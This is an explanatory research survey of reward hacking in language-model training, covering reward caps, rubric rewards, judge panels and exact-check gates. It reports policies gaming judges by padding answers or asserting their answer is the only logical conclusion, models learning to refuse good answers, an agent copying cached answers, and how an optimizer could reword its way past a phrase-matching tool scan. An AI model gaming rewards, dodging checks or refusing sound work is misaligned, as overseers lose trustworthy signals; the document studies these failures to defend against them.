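Fu and colleagues prove a limit that concerns the stability of training, not the loss of true quality. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return (the discounted sum of rewards that the critic has to predict) is at most 1/(1 − γ)². They set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so the limit is one million. The true variance is surely far smaller, because PAR gives only one reward, at the end of the answer, and a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

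A cap can limit how far the policy moves if training also subtracts a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient β, a policy more than 1/β nats from its starting point has a negative total, which is worse than not moving. The best policy under that objective is therefore within 1/β nats of the start. That limit is 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 200 nats for β = 0.005. Picking the best of a thousand answers moves the policy less than 6 nats, so the guarantee is nearly useless at β = 0.005.

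Smooth caps such as PAR have no effect on best-of-K selection, because they never change the order of two answers to the same prompt. A hard ceiling does have an effect, because all answers at or above it tie. If three of 16 answers reach the ceiling and one of them is an exploit, a random tie-break selects the exploit a third of the time, even if the judge gave it by far the highest score. But if the answer the judge scored highest really is the best, the tie-break will usually discard it.

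### GRPO rescales the reward

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels any change of scale in the rewards. Suppose again that the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, but that acceptance pays c instead of 1. That answer's advantage is

$$A = \frac{c - c/8}{c/\sqrt{8}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 2.47$$

The c cancels, so a reward of 0.01 pushes the policy exactly as hard as a reward of 100. If the judge accepts four of the eight, each accepted answer gets 0.94, again whatever the value of c. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Dividing by eight gives 2.65 and 1.00. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

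GRPO already caps the advantage of an answer in a group of eight at 2.47, whatever the rewards are. An answer that fools a yes-or-no judge gets exactly that maximum if the judge rejects the other seven. Applying a curve to the rewards doesn't help, because it only replaces the judge's two reward values with two others.

With graded scores, a nonlinear cap can change the spacing between answers. For example, a group might have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, where the 9 is an error. The advantages are as follows, with a single reference score of 1 for PAR.

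| Reward | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | −0.68 | −0.34 | 0.00 | 2.39 |
| Ceiling of 3 | −1.21 | −0.24 | 0.72 | 1.69 |
| Ceiling of 2 | −1.35 | −0.15 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| PAR | −1.18 | −0.25 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

Without a cap, the wrong answer gets all the positive advantage and the answers that scored 2 get none. With each cap, those answers get a share. The wrong answer still gets a large positive advantage in every row, so training still makes it more likely, but more slowly.

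The caps differ more once the whole group scores high, because under GRPO a hard ceiling can then stop the optimizer, while a sigmoid can't. Suppose four answers score four points above the reference and four score eight points above it. PAR's sigmoid gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.9997, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that small difference into advantages of −0.94 and 0.94. A ceiling below all eight scores makes the rewards identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops moving toward higher scores.

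PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the unshaped win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the judge's score kept rising. With PAR, the score and the win rate diverged in the same way, but the win rate ended near 0.62. On Gemma2-2B both versions were stable, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 to 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no critic to destabilize. The rescaling is another plausible reason, and their experiments don't separate the two.

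### Lost signal

A cap limits high scores whether they come from the judge's mistakes or from excellent answers, so it removes some of the incentive to turn a good answer into a very good one. *ODIN* (2024), a study of policies that pad their answers to please a reward model, tested clipping the reward at fixed limits of −c and c. A well-chosen c improved results for answers of about the original length. A tight limit such as c = 1 could hinder learning, because it also removed the reward for better answers. The study concluded that clipping needs careful tuning.

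How much useful information a cap discards depends on how reliable the judge's high scores are. In the PAR experiments, Fu and colleagues found that the judge's estimated preference for an answer tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. The relationship weakened beyond that point, so flattening the reward curve there discarded little useful information. The same curve would discard more if the judge could reliably rank excellent answers.

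Centering the curve on the reference score preserves more of the learning signal early in training. Suppose the reference answer scores 5 and the policy writes one that scores 6. An uncentered sigmoid gives rewards of 0.993 and 0.998, a difference too small to learn much from. PAR's centered sigmoid gives 0.50 and 0.73. The policy starts out as the reference model, so its first answers fall where the centered curve is steepest. In the experiments, a single reference answer per prompt was enough, and the uncentered sigmoid did much worse than PAR.

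Centering stops helping once the policy's answers score four or five points above the reference, because an extra point then adds only about 0.01 to the reward. A team could restore the signal by taking new reference answers from the improved policy, but the limit would then rise with the policy, as the running clip's limit did.

### Caps on the parts of a reward

Many rewards combine several scores, and capping the total doesn't stop a high score from making up for a low one. Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 10 for detail and for accuracy. An answer with 10 for detail and 2 for accuracy totals 12, which beats an answer with 6 for detail and 5 for accuracy, which totals 11. If each score is capped at 6, the first answer's total drops to 8 and the second answer wins.

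An early version of this idea limits the policy's average score on each reward component. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One component measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity to stand for true quality. As each component's score rose, this quality measure improved and then declined. They call the turning point the proxy point.

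Because the two components are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the pair by fitting a surface to data from several runs. Their most successful method then solves

$$\max_\pi\; -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar r_i(\pi) = \theta_i \;\text{ for each component } i$$

where r̄ᵢ is the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ is the target. In other words, the policy should reach the targets while staying as close as possible to its starting point. During training, the weight on a component rises while its average is below target and falls when the average is above. The weight can become negative, in which case the policy loses reward for going higher still.

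This method beat ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the plateau, while targets 10% too high let the policy go past the useful range. A variant closer to a plain cap, which maximized the total while keeping each component below its target, stayed within its limits but performed less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimization.

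The approach requires some access to true quality to find the targets, which a team with only a judge lacks. It also constrains only average scores, so a few answers can exploit a component heavily if others score below the target. The evidence comes from one small model and two reward components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model based on a language model, but still had to plot that model's scores against those of a better judge to find the turning point.

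More recent work applies the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge scores one by one. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. One of its rules gives diminishing returns once a criterion's score passes a threshold, so a policy gains more by improving its weak points. Another rule instead magnifies differences among high scores to help distinguish the best answers. The trained model gained 5.2 points on average over seven benchmarks, but that gain reflects the whole system, including its data selection and a rubric written to penalize exploits seen in early runs. An outside comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and losses on two tests of following precise instructions.

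Rubric criteria often stop providing a signal even without a cap. *RuACT* (2026) classifies a criterion as inactive for a prompt if it is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the policy's answers, or if it is out of the policy's reach. Inactive criteria made up 60.88% of the cases it examined. For saturated criteria, it uses finer-grained criticism to expose the remaining differences. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shifts training weight to criteria the policy can still learn from, while keeping the human-chosen weights for evaluation. These methods try to recover signal at the top of the scale, which a cap deliberately removes. If the judge's high scores are wrong, recovering that signal could bring the exploits back.

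Many rubric rewards are already bounded. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, which can't exceed 1. Policies still exploit such rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations on an additive rubric reward. Coverage of the expected content rose by five points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Two judges from different model families then compared answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all.

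*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same split between judges with and without a rubric, and traces it partly to what the rubric leaves out. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of the rubric weight in that experiment rewarded the presence of some statement. Training made the answers more complete, but also less concise and less accurate. A cap on each criterion would have made little difference, because the policy earned many small rewards for adding statements and was barely penalized for the padding.

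## Do several judges fail less than one?

A cap limits the reward from a wrong score but doesn't make the judge harder to fool. Teams add judges hoping that an answer that fools one won't fool the rest. This works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If several judges make the same mistake on an answer, the error can remain however their scores are combined.

### Ways to combine scores

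The simplest rule takes the mean of the J judges' scores, so an error by one judge moves the result by only 1/J of its size. A more cautious rule takes the minimum. A third starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, equal to a coefficient λ times the variance of the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_j r_j, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_j (r_j - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

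Suppose four judges score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.50 | 4 | 4.38 |
| Fools one judge | 10, 3, 3, 3 | 4.75 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Fools all four | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 9.00 |

The second answer has a higher mean than the honest one because a single large score outweighs the other three. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias a standard panel's result without limit. Capping each judge's score at 6 would lower the second answer's mean to 3.75 and put the honest answer ahead.

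Taking the minimum score protects against any exploit that at least one judge scores correctly. But the result is also wrong whenever the lowest score is a mistake. If one judge broke down as Wahi's did and returned 3 for everything, every answer that the others rated 3 or higher would get a 3, and the optimizer could not tell those answers apart.

The penalty also protects against exploits that fool only some of the judges, but it can overreact. In the table it gives the second answer 0.16, well below the lowest score from any judge. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why by deriving all three rules from one formula:

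$$R_\beta = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). The penalty is therefore an approximation, and it is inaccurate when one judge is far from the others. With β = 1, or λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives the second answer 3.29. Variance estimates from small panels are also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five judges according to Hahami and colleagues.

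Weight averaging combines several reward models with the same architecture into one judge by averaging their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites it as a way to make scores more reliable on answers unlike the training data. The merged judge takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it leaves no separate scores to compare, so a team can't apply the minimum or the penalty.

For judges that only accept or reject, taking the minimum score means requiring unanimous acceptance. Suppose three judges err independently, each accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones. Requiring unanimity cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% but rejects 27% of right answers, while a majority vote lowers both error rates to 2.8%. Youden's index, which determines whether training still works despite random error, is 0.80 for one judge, 0.94 for the majority vote and only 0.73 for unanimity.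 Requiring unanimity is therefore a poor defense against random errors and makes sense mainly against exploits that fool some judges but not all.

### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with panels instead of single judges. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each panel had five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

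One experiment used judges with 44 million parameters to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The panels' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single judges, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, quality still fell after a point when panels used the mean, but not when they used the minimum or the penalty.

Under PPO, the minimum and the penalty reduced the fall in quality but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably holding quality back. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2 for the same effect, which held quality back considerably. The advantage of a panel persisted with larger judges and with more training data, so a team can combine these improvements.

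In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion. They tested panels in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. In some panels the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while in others they had different seeds from pretraining onward. Both kinds beat single judges, and the panels with separate pretraining generalized better, but policies still exploited errors that every member made.

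These findings are compatible with those of Coste and colleagues. Like Gao and colleagues, they took their gold score from another reward model, which could miss errors it shared with the panel.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's mean error ē is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

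The effective number of judges, J_eff, is the number of independent judges whose mean would be as reliable as the panel's. If nine judges are worth two independent ones, then 1 + 8ρ = 9/2 = 4.5, so their average correlation ρ is about 0.44. If four are worth 1.5, then 1 + 3ρ = 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 and ρ is about 0.56. As a panel grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.44 even a thousand judges are worth less than 2.3 independent ones.

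| Judges | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.64 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.79 |

In best-of-K selection, the upper limit on the overstatement caused by selection is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of judges. Two effective judges therefore lower the limit by 29% compared with one. A larger search can cancel that gain, since the limit is the same for two effective judges choosing from 256 answers as for one judge choosing from 16.

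In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.440, which makes the nine judges worth 1.99 independent ones. Kohli also used three sets of 1,000 questions about what a short text implies or what best explains it, with 100 human answers to each question. The panel was worth between 2.18 and 2.48 independent judges on these sets.

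A majority vote of the nine judges was less accurate than the best single judge on three of the four datasets. On RewardBench the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. On the three question sets the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best judge on each scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because a team needs labeled cases to find out which judge is best. Without them, a team may well do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

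Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. On the first question set, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

In the first set, "wrong" means differing from the majority of 100 people, so nine models that agree with a large minority on a contested question would count as sharing an error. This could overstate the correlation, but when Kohli checked the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's effective number rose only to 2.67. It was even lower on the RewardBench items, which have fixed labels. A more serious limitation for optimization is that all these items were fixed, and the correlation might be different on answers that an optimizer has selected for their high scores.

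### What disagreement can't reveal

A team might hope to catch errors by distrusting answers on which its judges disagree. This catches errors specific to one judge but not shared ones. To see why, write judge j's error as c + u_j, where c is common to the whole panel and u_j belongs to that judge alone. Measure disagreement as the variance of the J scores for one answer. If the parts are independent and average zero, Afrin and Shihab show that

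$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The shared error shifts every judge's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between scores. In a panel of four judges whose shared error has a variance of 0.5 and whose individual errors each have a variance of 0.1, the average disagreement is 0.075, but the mean error has a variance of 0.525. In a second panel of four, with no shared error and an individual variance of 1, disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.75, but the mean error has a variance of only 0.25.

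No statistic computed only from the judges' scores can get around this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by taking any function h of the answer that averages zero over the policy's answers. Adding h to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, four judges who each give padded answers two points too many produce the same scores as four accurate judges rating answers that really are two points better. To distinguish the two cases, a team needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or exact answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

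*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, illustrates that agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy. Its two LLM judges, from different companies, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People gave clear labels to 23 of the runs where the judges agreed, and those labels matched the judges' verdict on only 18. The experimenters chose difficult cases for human labeling, so the judges were probably right more often on the rest.

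Methods that infer each judge's reliability from the votes can make the problem worse. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* analyzes methods that assume the judges err independently. When several judges make the same mistake, these methods can treat the agreement as strong evidence. In some settings, they get a constant share of cases wrong no matter how many judges a team adds, even if each judge is better than chance. The best possible rule in those settings drives the error toward zero, but it takes into account how the judges depend on one another.

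Outside measures of quality have errors too. If a team subtracts a noisy one from every judge's score, the same noise enters every judge's estimated error and looks like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors. Taking the covariance between the judges' errors estimated with one measure and those estimated with the other removes the noise on average. Independent errors are plausible for mathematics, where an exact answer key can serve as one of the measures. On open-ended prompts they had only learned judges, and the two they compared had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one was a poor measure of quality.

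### A theorem that excludes shared errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging reward models works under certain conditions. They assume that n models with bounded scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that the average score over that distribution equals the true reward for every prompt and answer. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy for the models' mean score with a KL penalty. As n grows, that policy's expected true reward approaches what training on the true reward would have achieved, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

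The proof first bounds the loss of true reward by a constant times the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers. Averaging n independent, unbiased judges divides that error by √n, so using four times as many judges halves this bound.

Assuming that judges are right on average rules out the errors that make panels fail. It sets the shared error c to zero for every answer, and assuming independence sets ρ to zero, so the effective number of judges is n. If every judge instead overrates some answers by c, the average converges to the true reward plus c, and training converges to the best policy for that wrong target. That policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, a shared error of 0.2 makes an answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to accurately scored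 answers as it should be, no matter how many judges are added.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work. Their experiments test other parts of the paper, so the result on panels is purely theoretical. It may describe a panel of retrained models fairly well if their errors come mostly from the random seed, but we can infer little from it about a panel whose members all learned from the same raters that longer answers are better.

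### Panels under optimization

Afrin and Shihab made the most careful recent measurement of selection with panels. They tested all 31 possible panels of five reward models, from single judges to all five together. A small policy with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, and each panel picked one. The comparisons used 120 test problems.

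Using all five judges raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement, with each problem's common offset removed, fell by 0.107. The rule for combining the judges' scores made little difference. Alternatives to the plain mean, including the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weighting judges by how their errors are related, gave between three fewer and one more correct selections out of 120, all within the margin of error.

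The policy solved only 3% of items, and for 59% of problems none of its 32 answers was correct. No judge could have helped with those, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules. A stronger policy might reveal larger differences.

In an earlier audit in the same paper, replacing one judge with a panel of four also reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice. Overstatement fell by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but regret fell by only 10% and 16%. The panel was worth about 1.5 judges. The audit used a held-out reward model as the measure of true quality, and noise in that model may have made the judges seem more correlated than they were. The audit also compared only one judge with one panel, so some of the improvement may reflect which judges it used.

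Liu and colleagues found that, in training with rubrics, a plain average of the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. They then gave more weight to confident judges and excluded answers from the GRPO update when the judges strongly disagreed. That version beat each judge used alone on a medical benchmark and a science benchmark. Disagreement can therefore help to discard unreliable training signals, but it can't expose an error that all the judges share.

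Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters against a panel of judges for long enough to see the panel fail. The model trained on GSM8K without seeing the answers, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would say "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. At first, the model acted as its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that it was the only logical conclusion.

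Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges, namely the model itself and fixed models from three other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed as before. The policy had found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

This failure is stronger evidence against using several judges than it would be if the reward were a plain average of probabilities, because averaging logarithms gives a confident rejection a lot of weight. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned 31%. But one of the four judges was the policy itself, and the published objective has no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had needed to stop the decline under PPO. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fully separate panel with a KL penalty would also have failed.

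A small amount of outside information helped more than the extra judges. When the model judged itself, including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of problems left only a slight late decline in accuracy. At 10%, accuracy remained stable.

Judges can also share the error of rejecting good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not remove the effect. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores would not help, because it rejects any answer that even one judge rejects.

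### Choosing judges and paying for them

Picking models from different companies is an unreliable way to get independent errors. In Kohli's main test, pairs from the same company had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven companies was worth 1.93 judges, less than the full panel of nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* offers a likely reason. Across more than 350 models, it found that shared developers and architectures increase correlation, but that larger and more accurate models tend to make the same errors even when they share neither. A team that picks the most accurate model from each company may end up with judges that fail on the same cases.

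Measuring the correlation directly on labeled cases and choosing the panel from the results is more reliable. Kohli recommends caution whenever the effective number is less than half the actual number. Ideally, the labeled cases should include answers from an optimized policy, because that is where the panel's errors matter. Removing a judge can also help. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely tracked those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. However, rewording the prompt or sampling the judges' replies more randomly left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94.

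Reweighting the judges did not make up for a poor choice of panel. Kohli estimated how accurate nine independent judges would have been and tested whether better voting rules could close the gap between the real panel and that estimate. The stable methods closed at most 11% of it. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset. Lowering the correlation would help much more. A drop from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth about 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

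A panel of J similar judges costs about J times as much to run as one, but the benefit of each extra judge shrinks quickly. At the correlation Kohli measured in the main test, the second judge adds 0.44 to the effective number of judges and the third adds about 0.25. The sixth through ninth together add only 0.22, so five judges provide 90% of what nine do.

Training costs depend on how much the judges differ. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model, as Coste and colleagues did, costs little compared with pretraining a larger one. The more effective panels of Eisenstein and colleagues require a separate pretraining run for each member, which few teams can afford. To save money, some developers give a single model several small output layers and treat each as a judge. Others train a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for each judge and share the rest of the model. *UMM-RM*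 cites a comparison in which panels of adapters resisted reward hacking better than panels of output layers. In both designs, an error from the shared part of the model will probably appear in every judge's score.

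## What do hard checks that overrule the judge catch?

A panel can't correct an error that all its judges share, but a check that doesn't use a language model may not make that error. A parser rejects malformed output no matter how many judges approve of it. Wahi gives such checks priority over the Teacher, the language model that reviews changes to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, an exact test can limit the reward a judge can give.

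### The acceptance rule

Wahi writes the rule for accepting a patch p as two conditions, the first for applying it and the second for keeping it:

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1, \qquad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

M(p) is 1 if the patch p passes the mechanical checks, and T(p) is 1 if it passes the Teacher's review. R is the training pass rate, measured with the current prompt S and with the patched prompt S ⊕ p. The second condition allows ties, so a patch with no measurable effect stays in the prompt.

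The system runs four mechanical checks:

| Check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Example cap | More than one new example |
| Edit cap | More than two edits to the instructions |
| Tool scan | Added text that tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services |
| Parse-and-contract test | A patch after which the program can't parse the prompt, or which changes the declared output format |

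The two caps also limit memorization, since an optimizer that can add text freely may write one narrow rule for each training case. The parse-and-contract test exists because a patch once changed the requested output from a JSON object, which has named fields, to a list. The agent's classifications were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the list, and such a crash could give a sound patch a pass rate of zero.

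The edit cap rises from two edits to five when the Critic, a language model that diagnoses failures, flags the prompt as needing restructuring. The cap therefore depends partly on a model's judgment, even though it is supposed to be independent of such judgments.

### Separate powers

Wahi also divides the work so that no component both proposes a change and applies it. The Critic explains why cases failed but may not write prompt text. The Optimizer drafts a patch from that diagnosis, and the Teacher grades the patch. All three see only training cases, have no tools and keep no memory between iterations. A fourth component, the Orchestrator, runs the evaluations, handles the files and applies approved patches.

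The code that runs these models disables their tools, so the restriction doesn't depend on the models following an instruction. Instructions proved unreliable in one of Wahi's suites, where agents without tools timed out on four cases because their prompt included an order to read a reference file. Adding an instruction not to call tools fixed two of the four. The other two passed only after the Optimizer moved the instruction above the original order and stated that it took priority.

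Wahi claims that no component both judges and acts, but this is true only of the three models without tools. The Orchestrator runs the mechanical checks, measures the pass rate and applies the patch, so a fault in it could defeat every safeguard at once. A fault in this kind of surrounding code got the prompt without a rubric promoted.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose a contract-review agent passes 60 of 81 training cases and keeps missing automatic-renewal clauses. The Critic reports that the prompt never mentions renewal. The Optimizer adds one example and drafts a rule telling the agent to open the company's contract policy and compare the renewal term with it.

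The tool scan rejects the patch because the rule includes an instruction to open a file. The Orchestrator returns that reason to the Optimizer, which writes the permitted term into the rule instead. The new version has one edit and one example, mentions no tools and does not change the output format, so it goes to the Teacher. The Teacher considers whether the rule would hold for contracts outside the training set and whether the example copies a training case, then approves the patch.

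The Orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the 81 cases, but only 57 pass, because the agent now flags every mention of renewal. The Critic analyzes the new failures and the Optimizer narrows the rule. The revised patch goes through the mechanical checks and the Teacher again. If 63 cases now pass, the system keeps the patch. It allows three attempts for each kind of rejection, then abandons the iteration and restores the last good prompt.

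These retries can weaken the gates. The Optimizer keeps its conversation between attempts, so it learns more from each rejection about what will pass. Wahi admits that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better targeted at the Teacher. The same could happen with the tool scan, which matches a list of known phrases. An Optimizer that learns that "open the file" is forbidden might write "consult the accompanying document" instead.

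### What the log contains

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty iterations on ten suites.

| Event | Count | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after a patch | 6 | Rerunning the training cases |
| Patch told the agent to use tools | 3 | Tool scan |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 | Example cap |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | An automatic gate or a human audit, depending on the passage |
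| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 | Canary case |

The six patches that caused regressions had all passed the four checks and the Teacher, and only the rerun exposed the damage. About one iteration in eight produced such a patch. One took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%, which in a suite of nine cases would mean a fall from eight passes to three. Reading a patch, whether by rule or by language model, was therefore a poor way to predict its effect.

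Wahi overstates the results by describing all 13 events as corrupted or regressed promotions that did not happen. The placeholder prompt did win promotion, and the canary case exposed an agent that was copying cached answers. Both incidents seem to date from early runs, before the full system existed. The four checks made five rejections. Two were for exceeding the example cap, but the Optimizer's own instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. The four checks' only clear catches were therefore three patches that mentioned tools.

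There was also no control run without the checks. Some of those three patches might have been harmless, or the rerun might have caught them anyway. On the largest suite, which has 100 cases, no guardrail intervened during the one run that Wahi describes in detail.

Wahi includes the rerun among the deterministic gates, but only the comparison of pass rates is deterministic. The agent's answers can vary from run to run, and in some suites an LLM judge grades them.

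### Gating a judge's reward

In reinforcement learning, the simplest gate multiplies the judge's score by 1 if the output passes an exact test and by 0 if it fails. The test might compare a final answer with an answer key or check that the output has the required fields. The judge's score then only affects how passing outputs rank against each other. A policy can still learn to produce text that the judge overrates, but this raises its reward only when the output passes the test.

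This gate's weakness is that a policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing an exact movie quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. In groups of eight, the first model would have at least one success in about 25% of groups, and the second in only 4%. Clay and colleagues found that a model can learn even behavior it almost never produces at first if it gets a sufficiently accurate reward for partial progress.

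A judge can supply that partial credit. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a report from Meta's FAIR laboratory, let the judge rank answers inside a narrow range that an exact verifier sets. They separate accepted from rejected answers and rescale the judge's scores within each set to run from 0 to 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

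With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore always earns less than an accepted one, whatever score the judge gives it.

Tao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. One training set contained problems whose answers the verifier could check reliably, and the other contained problems on which it had failed. They tested the trained models on both kinds of problem, using GPT-4o to compare answers with the answer key where exact checking was hard. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

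| Reward | Checkable training, checkable tests | Checkable training, hard-to-check tests | Hard-to-check training, checkable tests | Hard-to-check training, hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Judge alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Judge inside the verifier's ranges | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

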